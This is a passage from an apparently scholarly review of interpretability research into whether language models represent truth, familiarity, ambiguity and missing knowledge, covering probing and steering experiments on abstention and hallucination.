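Levinstein and Herrmann objected to both methods. They challenged trained probes with the negated-sentence test described in the first section. They also argued that the consistent direction found by the method without labels need not be a direction for truth, because many other properties reverse when a statement is negated, such as whether most people would accept it.

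Later tests have mostly supported these doubts. Orgad and colleagues reported in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2025) that probes trained to detect errors often failed to transfer between datasets, and concluded that models do not encode truthfulness in a single, universal way.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, questioned the use of probes that must label every statement true or false, even when the model has no information about it. They added statements about invented things, which no training text could have confirmed or refuted, and trained probes to sort statements into true, false and neither. In tests on 16 open-weight models, common probing methods did not find a reliable direction that transferred. The signals for truth and falsehood were not exact opposites, and "neither" had its own signal.

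The "neither" signal is the most relevant to epistemic states, because a model that tracks which claims it has not settled should treat an unknown claim differently from one it rejects. However, invented names are unfamiliar, so the probe might be detecting that unfamiliarity rather than suspended judgement.

Some newer methods try to predict errors without looking for a representation of truth. In *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied questions that a model must answer from a supplied passage. They extracted three directions from its hidden states, intended to measure whether the model relies on the passage, understands it and answers honestly. Combining the three predicted errors better than SAPLMA and transferred significantly better to new datasets. But a model that ignores the passage is likely to make mistakes, so the method could succeed even if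 the model does not represent whether its answer is true.

### Associated and unassociated errors

Cheang and colleagues argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject of the question, and that such recall often coincides with a correct answer. They use this to explain why error probes work in some cases and fail in others.

Cheang and colleagues distinguish associated errors from unassociated ones. If a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", the error is associated. It comes from something the model learned, since Obama's name often appears near Chicago's. If the model completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland", the error is unassociated. The model may have no information about her and simply have produced a plausible city.

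To separate the two kinds of error, they ran each prompt normally and then again with later tokens blocked from attending to the person's name, and measured how much the next-token distribution changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they counted the error as associated, and otherwise as unassociated.

The prompts asked for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. LLaMA-3-8B completed 3,506 of the 12,293 prompts correctly. Of its errors, 1,406 were associated and 7,381 were unassociated.

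Associated errors produced hidden states much like those of correct answers. At the person's name, the hidden states had about the same norm in both cases, whereas those for unassociated errors had norms around 5 per cent smaller in the middle layers. At the last token of the prompt, hidden states for different people started out similar and then diverged. By layer 25, their average cosine similarity was about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated errors, but about 0.5 for unassociated errors. One would expect this higher similarity if the hidden states for unassociated errors depended little on the name and mostly on the wording the prompts shared.

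The researchers then tested how well several signals could tell each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B.

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |

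Sampling five answers and checking whether they agreed gave a similar pattern, with 0.84 for unassociated errors and 0.62 for associated ones.

Training the model to refuse produced the same contrast. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA on 1,000 unassociated errors paired with refusals and 1,000 correct answers left unchanged. On new prompts, the model refused 82 per cent of those where it had previously made an unassociated error, 28 per cent of those where it had made an associated error, and 29.5 per cent of those it had answered correctly. The training had therefore not taught it to tell associated errors from correct answers. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it refused only 33 per cent of new prompts where it had previously made an associated error.

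The results roughly fit a signal of recall, which should separate correct answers only from unassociated errors, whereas a general signal of truth should separate them from both kinds of error.

However, some of the contrast follows from how the researchers sorted the errors. By definition, associated errors depend on the name more than the average correct answer does, so a probe that reads attention to the name can do little to tell the two apart. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that disrupting the hidden states at the name and at the last token, which they had not used for sorting, also affected correct answers and associated errors in similar ways. But these measurements probably all reflect how much the answer depends on the name.

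Sorting the correct answers the same way would give a cleaner test. Some of them must depend on the name less than average, perhaps because the model guessed right. Unlike a probe that detects truth, one that detects recall should classify these as errors. The correct answers that the fine-tuned model refused to give may include such cases.

The AUROC of 0.69 for associated errors is also clearly better than chance. It may reflect a weak signal of truth, but it could come from the type of question. If the model gets birth dates right more often than mothers' names, a probe can gain some accuracy just by detecting which one the question is about.

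These results are discouraging for anyone who wants to catch errors, particularly about well-known subjects. Associated errors made up only 1 per cent of LLaMA's answers about the people with the fewest page views, but 14 per cent of its answers about those with the most. The results are less damaging to the idea that models hold epistemic states. If a model has learned that Obama was born in Chicago, it has something like a false belief, and an internal record of what it takes to be true should look the same for false beliefs as for true ones.

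### Errors where the right answer can be decoded

The model might also have stored the right birthplace and still answered "Chicago". Ruscio and Thompson looked for such cases in eight open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using 500 factual questions. They counted a failure whenever the first token of the right answer was not the top-ranked output token, ignoring punctuation and similar tokens. They then checked whether the middle layers favoured that token over up to eight wrong answers to the same type of question.

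They read the middle layers in three ways. The logit lens applies the model's own output step to an earlier hidden state. A tuned version of the lens also corrects for differences between layers. The third method was the trained probe described above. Depending on the model and the method, the right answer ranked first in 23 to 43 per cent of failures. The methods often found it in different failures, and all three found it in only 10 to 16 per cent.

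This fits a signal of recall better than a signal of truth, but it suggests that recall is a matter of degree and that several answers can compete. All three methods compare how strongly the hidden state supports different tokens, and none reveals a separate marker of the true answer. In the Obama example, the hidden state might support "Honolulu" somewhat and "Chicago" more. Cheang and colleagues' method would count "Chicago" as an associated error without showing that "Honolulu" was also available. Blocking attention from the subject in the model failures Ruscio and Thompson studied would show whether the decodable ones are mostly of this kind.

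Ruscio and Thompson also increased the support for the right answer in the final hidden state to a level typical of questions the model had answered correctly. The first token of the right answer then ranked highest in 83 to 92 per cent of failures, compared with less than 1 per cent after a random change of the same size. This does not show that the models knew those answers, because the researchers had to supply the right token. The intervention also worked less often in failures where the logit lens had found the right answer than in comparable failures where it had not. Even with the first token corrected, only 30 to 38 per cent of the full answers were right.

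Questions that a model answered correctly in one format and incorrectly in another give better evidence of stored knowledge. The researchers copied the hidden state at the last token from the successful run into the failing one, about three-quarters of the way through the network. This recovered the right first token in 56 to 89 per cent of cases, compared with 0 to 12 per cent when the hidden state came from a different question. There were only 18 to 45 such pairs of runs for each model, but in these cases the model had information about the answer, and the format affected whether that information reached the output.

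Such errors are not clearly cases of either missing knowledge or false belief. Ruscio and Thompson warn that being able to decode an answer "should not be interpreted as a belief state". The correct token can be present in the middle layers even when the model does not, on balance, treat it as true.

### Missing knowledge and irreducible variation

A probe for errors doesn't show what kind of uncertainty the model has. Ahdritz and colleagues tried to separate missing knowledge from irreducible variation by using a larger model's certainty to estimate what a smaller model could have known.

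Their probe on LLaMA 7B had an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.54 for entropy. When the researchers retrained the small model's output layer to match the larger model's predictions, the entropy of the new predictions reached 0.63. An ensemble of 14 fine-tuned versions reached 0.64. For Pythia 1.4B, entropy reached 0.75 with the retrained output layer, compared with 0.86 for the linear probe. Much of the information the probes used was therefore hard to recover from the entropy of the predictions, particularly in LLaMA.

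But the probe might be detecting that the text calls for a specific fact, rather than that the model doesn't know it. The tokens on which the larger model was certain tended to be dates, people's names and technical terms, so a probe could learn to recognise where such facts belong. The researchers had selected tokens on which the small model was unsure, and being unsure of a specific fact usually means not knowing it. A probe could therefore succeed by recognising that the text has only one right continuation, without finding any internal state that registers the small model's lack of knowledge.

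The controls make the simplest versions of this explanation less likely. The probe can't rely on the preceding token alone, and it transferred to computer code, where names and dates appear in different contexts. A more informative test would compare places that all call for a name, some where the small model knows it and some where it doesn't. A probe that separated the two groups would be detecting something about the model's own knowledge.

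### Neurons that respond to ambiguous questions

In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) looked for a signal of ambiguity in three open-weight models. They used two datasets that pair each ambiguous question with a clearer version. AmbigQA, for example, pairs "Who won MVP at the All-Star game 2018?" with a version that specifies the NBA. In SituatedQA, the clearer version adds a missing time or place.

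The researchers averaged the hidden states at layer 14 over all the tokens in each question and trained linear probes on 400 questions of each kind. They then looked for the neurons (single positions in the hidden state) that the probes relied on most. They found one in Mistral 7B, one in Gemma 7B and three in Llama 3.1 8B. Probes using only these neurons were nearly as accurate as probes using the whole hidden state.

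The researchers tested whether the neurons affect behaviour by steering the hidden states towards abstention on 500 ambiguous questions that each model had answered directly. They counted both refusals and requests for clarification as abstention.

| Result | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| **AmbigQA** | | | |
| Probe accuracy, all neurons | 93.3% | 90.7% | 95.3% |
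| Probe accuracy, selected neurons | 90.3% | 88.6% | 92.0% |
| Abstention after steering all neurons | 68.8% | 62.8% | 53.6% |
| Abstention after steering selected neurons | 18.0% | 52.0% | 13.2% |
| **SituatedQA** | | | |
| Probe accuracy, all neurons | 94.1% | 95.4% | 97.1% |
| Probe accuracy, selected neurons | 92.4% | 94.0% | 96.9% |
| Abstention after steering all neurons | 73.6% | 93.2% | 56.8% |
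| Abstention after steering selected neurons | 23.8% | 50.4% | 11.6% |

The same neurons stood out in both datasets, and probes trained on one dataset worked well on the other. The probes also classified 89 to 98 per cent of 1,000 mostly unambiguous trivia questions as clear. Methods based on prompting the same models identified ambiguous questions with only 47 to 60 per cent accuracy. Steering in the opposite direction made the models answer 17 to 56 per cent of the ambiguous questions on which they had previously abstained.

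These probes cover more varied questions than Karamolegkou and colleagues' probes for the telescope sentence, but they may be detecting length or detail instead of ambiguity. The clear questions are rewrites with added detail, so they tend to be longer and to contain more names, places and dates. Zhang and colleagues report no control for length. Transfer between the datasets doesn't rule this out, because both have the same pattern, and trivia questions also tend to be long and detailed.

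Averaging hidden states over tokens makes a question's length particularly easy to detect. Sun and colleagues showed in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) that a few fixed dimensions of a transformer's hidden state often have enormous values at the first token, almost regardless of the text. Suppose one such dimension has a value of 300 at the first token and about 0 elsewhere. Its average is 30 over a question of 10 tokens and 20 over a question of 15. That dimension alone would separate short questions from long ones, even though it contains no information about ambiguity.

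Three of Zhang and colleagues' findings about these neurons and probes fit this explanation. There are very few such neurons, they are the same in both datasets, and the probes reach nearly full accuracy within the first five layers. The explanation is still a conjecture, but researchers could test it by leaving the first token out of the average or by comparing ambiguous and clear questions of equal length.

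The steering results are inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues derived the steering direction by comparing clear questions with ambiguous ones on which the model had already abstained, so it could represent a general tendency to refuse. After steering, Gemma answered a question about Iraq's current prime minister by saying that it had no access to real-time information, which is a refusal but doesn't identify an ambiguity. The researchers also did not test whether changing random neurons by the same amount would have a similar effect.

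Even a probe that passed all these controls would show only that the model distinguishes ambiguous questions from clear ones, not that it represents the possible readings or gives each a weight.

### Questions with several right answers

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, tested whether existing methods can measure missing knowledge when a question has more than one right answer. They assume that each question has a true distribution p\* over its right answers and compare it with the model's distribution p:

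CE(p\*, p) = H(p\*) + KL(p\* ‖ p)

The left side is the model's total uncertainty. H(p\*) is the entropy of the true distribution, which measures irreducible variation. The last term measures missing knowledge as the distance between the two distributions:

KL(p\* ‖ p) = Σ p\*(a) log₂ [ p\*(a) / p(a) ]

If there is only one right answer, H(p\*) is 0 and the missing knowledge is −log₂ of the probability the model gives that answer. High entropy then guarantees a lot of missing knowledge, because a model that spreads its probability widely can't give much of it to the right answer. Low entropy usually means little missing knowledge, if the model is seldom confidently wrong. This explains why semantic entropy works well on ordinary trivia questions.

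The guarantee doesn't hold when a question has several right answers. Fire needs heat, fuel and oxygen, so a model asked to name one of them might reasonably give each a probability of one third. The entropy of that prediction is 1.58 bits, but if the three answers are equally likely in the true distribution, none of it reflects missing knowledge. As in the output-layer argument, a model guessing among three candidates for a question with one right answer could produce the same probabilities, and all 1.58 bits would then reflect missing knowledge.

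Tomov and colleagues show that ensembles have the same problem. If three models are each certain of a different component of fire, they disagree as much as possible, yet the average of their predictions exactly matches the true distribution.

To test this, the researchers estimated p\* for 468 questions from the MAQA dataset and 2,553 from AmbigQA. They rephrased each question to ask for one answer, as in "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", and counted how often Wikipedia passages supported each answer. They found support for Elsa 188 times and for Anna 91 times, which gave estimated true probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. Estimates from two other large collections of text were mostly similar.

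The table gives the chance that each method correctly ranks two questions by how much knowledge the model lacks. Guessing would score 0.5. The ranges cover six versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B. The ensemble combined the three models. TriviaQA questions have one right answer.

| Method | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
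| Repeated-answer test | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Small neural network as probe | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Ensemble | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

The repeated-answer test by Yadkori and colleagues, which shows a model its own answer, did little better than semantic entropy here, even though it was designed for questions with several right answers. Using larger models did not help either. On MAQA, semantic entropy scored 0.69 for Gemma 3 1B but 0.52 for Gemma 3 27B. Tomov and colleagues suggest that small models often don't know the answers, so their high entropy does indicate missing knowledge.

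The mathematical argument applies to output probabilities and ensembles. For probes there is only experimental evidence, which is weaker. The researchers probed only the token just before the answer, and MAQA provided only about 300 questions for training each probe. When they trained probes to separate questions with more than 1 bit of missing knowledge from the rest, instead of predicting the exact amount, the AUROCs on the two datasets were between 0.64 and 0.71, clearly better than guessing but well below the 0.74 to 0.83 for TriviaQA.

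The experiment's definition of missing knowledge can also misclassify a model that knows the answer. Suppose a model knows that both Elsa and Anna are princesses in *Frozen* but almost always says Elsa. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, its distance from the Wikipedia distribution is about 1.3 bits, which would put it in the group with high missing knowledge, even though it knows everything needed to answer the question. If its hidden states correctly indicated that it knew the answer, a probe that read them would score worse. Such cases are probably common among the instruction-tuned versions, since these gave a single answer to most questions. Tomov and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models would converge on the Wikipedia frequencies even with unlimited data.

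The near-chance scores therefore show that existing methods poorly predict how far a model departs from the frequencies of answers in text. They are weaker evidence that models cannot distinguish knowing several answers from knowing none.

### Whether the two results conflict

Zhang and colleagues succeeded in detecting ambiguity while Tomov and colleagues' probes failed, though both groups used AmbigQA. Their different targets could explain the different results. Zhang and colleagues tried to detect whether a question needs clarification, whereas Tomov and colleagues tried to measure how much knowledge a model lacks when a question has several right answers. A model could represent the first without the second, just as someone can see that "Who won the deciding match?" is unclear without knowing who won any of the matches.

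The questions also differed. Tomov and colleagues set aside ambiguity that a clarification could remove. They asked for "one princess", which made it explicit that any of several answers was acceptable. The question then has only one reading, so it is no longer ambiguous in the sense used here.

Ahdritz and colleagues' result is compatible with both. They left out borderline tokens and ignored cases that mix uncertainty from missing knowledge with uncertainty from ambiguity. Tomov and colleagues' questions often combine the two, for example when a model knows two of three right answers.

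The two kinds of probe might be useful together. Tomov and colleagues found that for questions with the most irreducible variation, the usual relationship reversed for many of the methods, and low entropy went with more missing knowledge, because the model had settled on one answer when many were right. A probe that could estimate how many right answers a question has would indicate which way to interpret the entropy. Testing this would require questions matched for length and detail, some with one right answer and some with several, and a measure of missing knowledge that doesn't penalise a model for always giving the same correct answer.

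## Testing whether the model uses a familiarity signal

A probe can read a signal that doesn't affect a model's behaviour. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, found a clear case in Bielik, a family of Polish language models. Hidden states separated well-known names from invented ones almost perfectly, even in the smallest model, yet the models wrote fluent biographies of invented athletes. On the same prompts, Gemma-4-12B refused in all five attempts for 24 of 42 invented athletes, but for only 7 of 42 well-known ones.

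Gemma's refusals therefore correlate with unfamiliarity, but some other property of the names could explain both. The fifth requirement for an explicit epistemic state is that the model uses the signal. To show this, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the model's behaviour changes too. They have done this most thoroughly for familiarity, meaning whether the model recognises a person, film or place as one it can recall facts about.

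### Latents for known and unknown entities

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, gave Gemma 2 2B sentences to complete about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the cases in between. A sparse autoencoder then decomposed the hidden state at the last token of each name, and the researchers gave every latent a separation score:

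s = (share of unknown entities that activate it) − (share of known entities that activate it)

To find known-entity latents, they reversed the subtraction. They ranked each latent by its lowest score across the four entity types, so a latent that worked only for films would rank low. The highest-ranked known-entity latent responded to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the highest-ranked unknown-entity latent responded to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

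The researchers then steered the instruction-tuned version of the model with these latents:

x′ = x + αd

where x is the hidden state, d is the latent's direction and α sets the strength. They applied this change from the last token of the name to the end of the prompt. On 100 questions about unknown entities, adding the unknown-entity direction made the model refuse almost every time. Adding the known-entity direction slightly reduced refusals. For example, the model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but invented an answer under steering.

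Two further results suggest that the model uses the unknown-entity direction in its own computation. Changing the weights so that no component could write along this direction sharply reduced refusals. Steering with the direction also reduced attention to the entity's name in later heads, including those that normally retrieve facts about the entity.

However, the steering was very strong. With α between 400 and 550, the added vector was about twice as long as the hidden state.

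### A default refusal that familiarity suppresses

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They approximated parts of the model with 30 million features, which are similar to latents, and traced how the features influenced one another on particular prompts.

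When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied with an apology that it had no record of such a person. A group of "can't answer" features promoted this reply. Other features, which respond to almost any question put to the assistant, activated this group, so refusal appears to be the default. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model answered "Basketball".

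This mechanism can misfire. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the known-entity features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name, and they inhibited the refusal. Turning these features down far enough made the model refuse. When asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model declined to name a paper, and the known-entity features were inactive.

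If this account is right, the signal depends more on the name than on the question asked about it. A model can recognise Karpathy without being able to recall any of his papers, so familiarity is at best a rough indicator of whether it can answer.

The interventions supported most of the account. Increasing the known-answer features made the model assign Batkin a seemingly random sport. But increasing the unknown-name features did not make it refuse to answer the question about Jordan, and interventions generally had to be strong compared with the features' ordinary values. Lindsey and colleagues infer that they had found only part of the mechanism. They also say that they chose examples where the method worked, and that it gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

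Strong interventions can mislead researchers because a model may respond to an extreme value through a pathway it never otherwise uses. If that pathway produces the expected behaviour, researchers may mistake it for the normal mechanism. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common intervention methods produce hidden states unlike those that arise naturally. The difference is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can also activate such a dormant pathway.

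### Association, control, sufficiency and use

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, re-examined Ferrando and colleagues' latents with this problem in mind. They distinguish four claims about a feature, which can be a latent, a direction or a set of latents:

- **Association:** the feature separates two conditions, such as known and unknown entities, on new examples.
- **Control:** changing the feature changes a behaviour, such as how often the model abstains.
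- **Sufficiency:** giving the feature the value it has in one condition reproduces the behaviour of that condition in the other.
- **Use:** the behaviour depends on the value the feature ordinarily has.

Che and Li limit their tests of sufficiency and use to values in the feature's natural range, meaning the values it takes on ordinary inputs without intervention. On 400 questions about unknown entities, the unknown-entity latent had a median value of 4.8 and a maximum of 31.7. The published steering pushed it to about 118 even at the lower end of the range of strengths used.

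The tests use pairs of questions. Let c₀ be a question about a known entity and c₁ a matching question about an unknown one, with natural feature values Z₀ and Z₁. Y(c, z) is the behaviour on question c when the researchers set the feature to z. Here it is 1 if the model abstains and 0 if it answers. The average natural difference in behaviour is

D = E[ Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀) ]

Installation copies the unknown entity's value into the question about the known one. Removal does the reverse:

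installation = E[ Y(c₀, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀) ] / D

removal = E[ Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₁, Z₀) ] / D

A result of 1 means the exchange accounts for the whole difference, and 0 means it accounts for none of it. Installing the familiarity signal tests whether it is sufficient to produce the behavior, while removing it tests whether the model uses it.

Downstream rescue is another test of use. The researchers first edit an earlier layer in a way that changes both the feature and the behaviour. They then restore the feature to its natural value while leaving the earlier edit in place:

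rescue = E[ Y(U+R) − Y(U) ] / E[ Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(U) ]

where Y(U) is the behaviour after the earlier edit and Y(U+R) is the behaviour after the restoration as well. If the earlier edit affected abstention mainly through this feature, restoring the feature should undo most of the effect. Che and Li take the larger of the removal and rescue scores as the strength of use.

### A worked example

Che and Li applied the tests to a direction in Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct and one in Gemma 2 2B-IT, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B. Each direction was the difference between the model's average hidden states for known and unknown entities. The table shows how many questions the models abstained on.

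| Condition | Llama (400 pairs) | Gemma (148 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Known entity, no change | 120 | 45 |
| Known entity, unknown value installed | 280 | 56 |
| Unknown entity, no change | 299 | 86 |
| Unknown entity, known value copied in (removal) | 287 | 61 |
| Unknown entity, earlier layer edited | 249 | 64 |
| Unknown entity, earlier layer edited, direction restored | 262 | 66 |

For Llama, the natural difference is 299 − 120 = 179 abstentions. The scores are

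installation = (280 − 120) / 179 ≈ 0.89

removal = (299 − 287) / 179 ≈ 0.07

rescue = (262 − 249) / (299 − 249) = 0.26

Installing the value thus makes Llama treat known entities almost as it treats unknown ones, but removing it from questions about unknown entities has little effect. An experimenter who ran only the first test would probably conclude that the direction causes abstention, while one who ran only the second would probably think it hardly matters.

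### What the audit found

The published latents passed the tests of association and control. On 800 held-out entities, the known-entity latent had an AUROC of 0.87 and the unknown-entity latent had one of 0.75. Steering with the unknown-entity latent raised the abstention rate on 400 questions from 33 to 79 per cent.

Che and Li then set this latent to a fixed value at the last token of the name. On another 400 questions about unknown entities, the model abstained 37.0 per cent of the time without intervention. Setting the latent near the top of its natural range, at 15.5, raised the rate to 38.5 per cent, a change of 1.5 percentage points with a 95 per cent interval from −1.2 to 4.2. Setting it to 117.8, the value that the published steering reaches, raised abstention to 49.0 per cent.

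The extreme value therefore had a clear effect and the natural one did not. But even the extreme value raised abstention by only 12 points when applied at this one token. The published steering, which also changes the tokens after the name, raised it by 46 points. Much of the published effect evidently depends on where researchers intervene as well as how strongly. A test with natural values at all of those tokens would be fairer.

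The table below gives the results of the paired tests, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

| Feature | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity latent, Gemma | 0.12 (−0.10 to 0.34) | 0.07 (−0.12 to 0.29) | not tested |
| Known-entity latent, Gemma | 0.05 (−0.15 to 0.24) | 0.20 (0.00 to 0.39) | not tested |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma | 0.27 (0.12 to 0.42) | 0.61 (0.46 to 0.77) | 0.09 (0.00 to 0.23) |
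| Known–unknown direction, Llama | 0.89 (0.84 to 0.95) | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) | 0.26 (0.12 to 0.40) |
| Agreement features, decoder update | 0.95 (0.92 to 0.97) | 0.95 (0.91 to 0.98) | 0.88 (0.81 to 0.93) |
| Agreement features, encoder-constrained update | 0.80 (0.77 to 0.83) | 0.98 (0.94 to 1.02) | 0.56 (0.47 to 0.65) |

None of the four results for the published latents is clearly different from 0. The results rule out that either latent accounts for most of the difference in abstention at this token, but the intervals are wide enough that a latent could still account for a quarter or more of it.

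In a separate experiment, Che and Li tested the known-entity latent more precisely. They asked questions about the same entity under a common name and a rare one, such as the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation "BFP4F". Across 500 pairs, accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher with the common name. Copying the whole hidden state from the common-name question into the rare-name question raised accuracy by almost as much, 10.6 points. Copying only the latent's value changed accuracy by −0.2 points (−2.0 to 1.6). The information that helped the model was therefore present at that layer and token, but this latent did not carry it. The experiment measured accuracy, so it doesn't show what drives abstention.

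The agreement features, 147 latents in Pythia-70M that indicate whether a subject is singular or plural, are an example of a strong result. The model prefers "is" after phrases such as "The nurse" and "are" after phrases such as "The nurses". Swapping the latents' values between such phrases nearly swapped the model's preferences, even for nouns that were not used to choose the latents.

This success shows that the tests can detect a feature that a model uses, but the comparison with familiarity is uneven. The agreement set covers all six layers of its model, including the point just before the output, whereas each familiarity latent is a single direction at a single layer. A test that changes many latents across all layers is much more likely to account for the behaviour.

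### Redundancy

A model can use a signal and still behave normally when researchers remove it, because another component may carry the same information. Suppose a model abstains if either of two signals is high. Installing one makes it abstain, but removing one changes nothing if the other is still high. If the model abstains only when both are high, removing one stops it from abstaining, but installing one is not enough. Llama's direction resembles the first case and Gemma's the second.

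Redundancy doesn't fully explain Llama's results. If either signal were enough to cause abstention, restoring one after an earlier edit had lowered both should bring abstention back. The rescue score should then be high, but Llama's was only 0.26. Perhaps the earlier edit also disrupted something else that abstention requires, or perhaps installation works partly through a route that the model doesn't normally use.

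Removing a signal at one token can also miss copies elsewhere. Che and Li used 100 prompts to study a direction for refusing instructions. Setting it to its usual value for answered prompts at one layer and token lowered refusals by 6 percentage points, while removing it at every layer and token lowered them by 45 points. Ferrando and colleagues' weight change also acted on the whole network, so its large effect is compatible with the weak effect of removing their latent. But removing a direction everywhere also deletes any other information the model represents along it, so the larger effect may not come only from removing the signal.

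### Whether one latent is the right unit

A sparse autoencoder's latents may not match the units that a model computes with. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead analyzes attention heads and feed-forward networks. It studies ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, including two versions of Qwen 3.5, on questions that have no definite answer or lack the necessary information.

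They summarised each model's decision just before its first output token as

m = (highest score of a token that starts an answer) − (highest score of a token that starts an abstention)

The scores are the numbers the model converts into probabilities. A positive m means the model leans towards answering. In 97.6 per cent of cases, the sign of m matched what the model then did. On average, m was positive for 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions.

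Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each component and trained the gates to raise m on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then pushed all the gates open or closed and kept the components whose gates resisted, which made up 2 to 12 per cent of the total, depending on the model. The components that promoted answering tended to be in earlier layers than those that promoted abstention. This suggests that a model may detect that a question is unanswerable, but too weakly or too late to outweigh the components that promote answering.

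Removing the abstention components turned 17.1 per cent of decisions from abstaining to answering and 7.8 per cent the other way. Removing the components labelled as promoting answers also made the models answer more, changing 31.7 per cent of decisions in that direction. The labels describe how a component helps to separate the two kinds of question, so they do not reliably predict the effect of removing it. The researchers also switched components off or amplified them instead of exchanging natural values, so their results do not meet Che and Li's standard for use. The results still make it less likely that one latent alone controls abstention.

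### How researchers write the value

The two sets of results for the agreement features differ only in how Che and Li changed the hidden state. An autoencoder's encoder computes the latents' values from a hidden state, and its decoder builds a hidden state from those values. In the decoder update, Che and Li added the required change along the decoder's directions. In the encoder-constrained update, they searched for a change that would make the encoder compute almost exactly the values they wanted.

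The second method matched the requested values far more closely but reproduced the behaviour less well. Installation fell from 0.95 to 0.80 and rescue from 0.88 to 0.56. This can happen because later layers read the hidden state itself, not the latent values the encoder computes from it. Two hidden states can have the same latent values but differ in other ways that affect the model's behaviour.

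A claim that a model uses a latent is incomplete unless it specifies the layer, the tokens and the method of changing the latent. These details matter even when the latent is set to a value it takes naturally, because that value may not fit the rest of the hidden state. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with states that fill a disc. If the disc has radius 1 and is centred on the origin, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc even though each coordinate occurs in natural states.

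### Results on other models

Work on newer models has mostly reproduced the familiarity signal, with mixed results for steering. Vicentino (2026), in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, found a latent in Qwen3.6-27B that separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.81, but steering with it did not improve the model's choice of when to refuse. Removing 200 latents together raised wrong answers about known entities from 62 to 77 per cent and reduced correct answers from 8 per cent to none. The low starting accuracy makes it hard to tell how much the "known" label meant for this model. Still, the experiment shows why a statistically strong effect isn't enough, since the removal changed behaviour without revealing a mechanism that matches refusals to knowledge.

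Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a similar gap in Gemma 2 2B-IT. From the fifth layer onwards, a probe perfectly separated questions about real entities from questions about invented ones, such as the country "Norlandia". One latent was active on 88 per cent of the invented entities and none of the real ones, but amplifying it, even to 50 times its value, did not change refusals.

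The researchers had more success with a direction partly built from the output weights for words such as "cannot". It raised refusals from 13 to 60 per cent on a separate set of questions about invented entities that were less obviously fake. But pushing a model towards refusal words near its output directly encourages it to refuse, so this is weak evidence about whether refusal normally depends on familiarity. Llama 3.2 1B, by contrast, refused every question about the invented entities without intervention, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B refused about 40 per cent.

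Steering worked much better in Gemma-4-12B. Brzezinka's *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports steering the model along a direction that separates well-known athletes from obscure and invented ones. Pushing towards unfamiliarity raised the refusal rate for well-known athletes from 24 to 100 per cent. Pushing towards familiarity lowered the rate for obscure and invented athletes from 73 per cent to zero, and the model invented biographies instead. Random directions of the same size never produced a refusal and often made the text incoherent.

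The vectors that first produced these full effects were about 39 and 13 per cent as long as the hidden state, so the steering was much weaker than in Ferrando and colleagues' experiment. It could still have pushed the hidden state outside its natural range if the state normally varies little along this direction. The intervention also acted on every token, including those in the answer. Brzezinka therefore concludes that the direction can control refusal, but not that the model's normal judgement of familiarity controls it.

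Gemma's ordinary refusals also depended on the subject. It refused in 52 to 64 per cent of its answers about real people, depending on their profession, but in only 3 per cent of its answers about cities. The largest Bielik model, PLLuM-12B (another Polish model) and Qwen3-14B never refused in 1,600 answers each, although probes could separate real from invented entities in all three. Whether a model acts on familiarity seems to depend on a learned policy as well as on the signal.

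### What a convincing intervention must include

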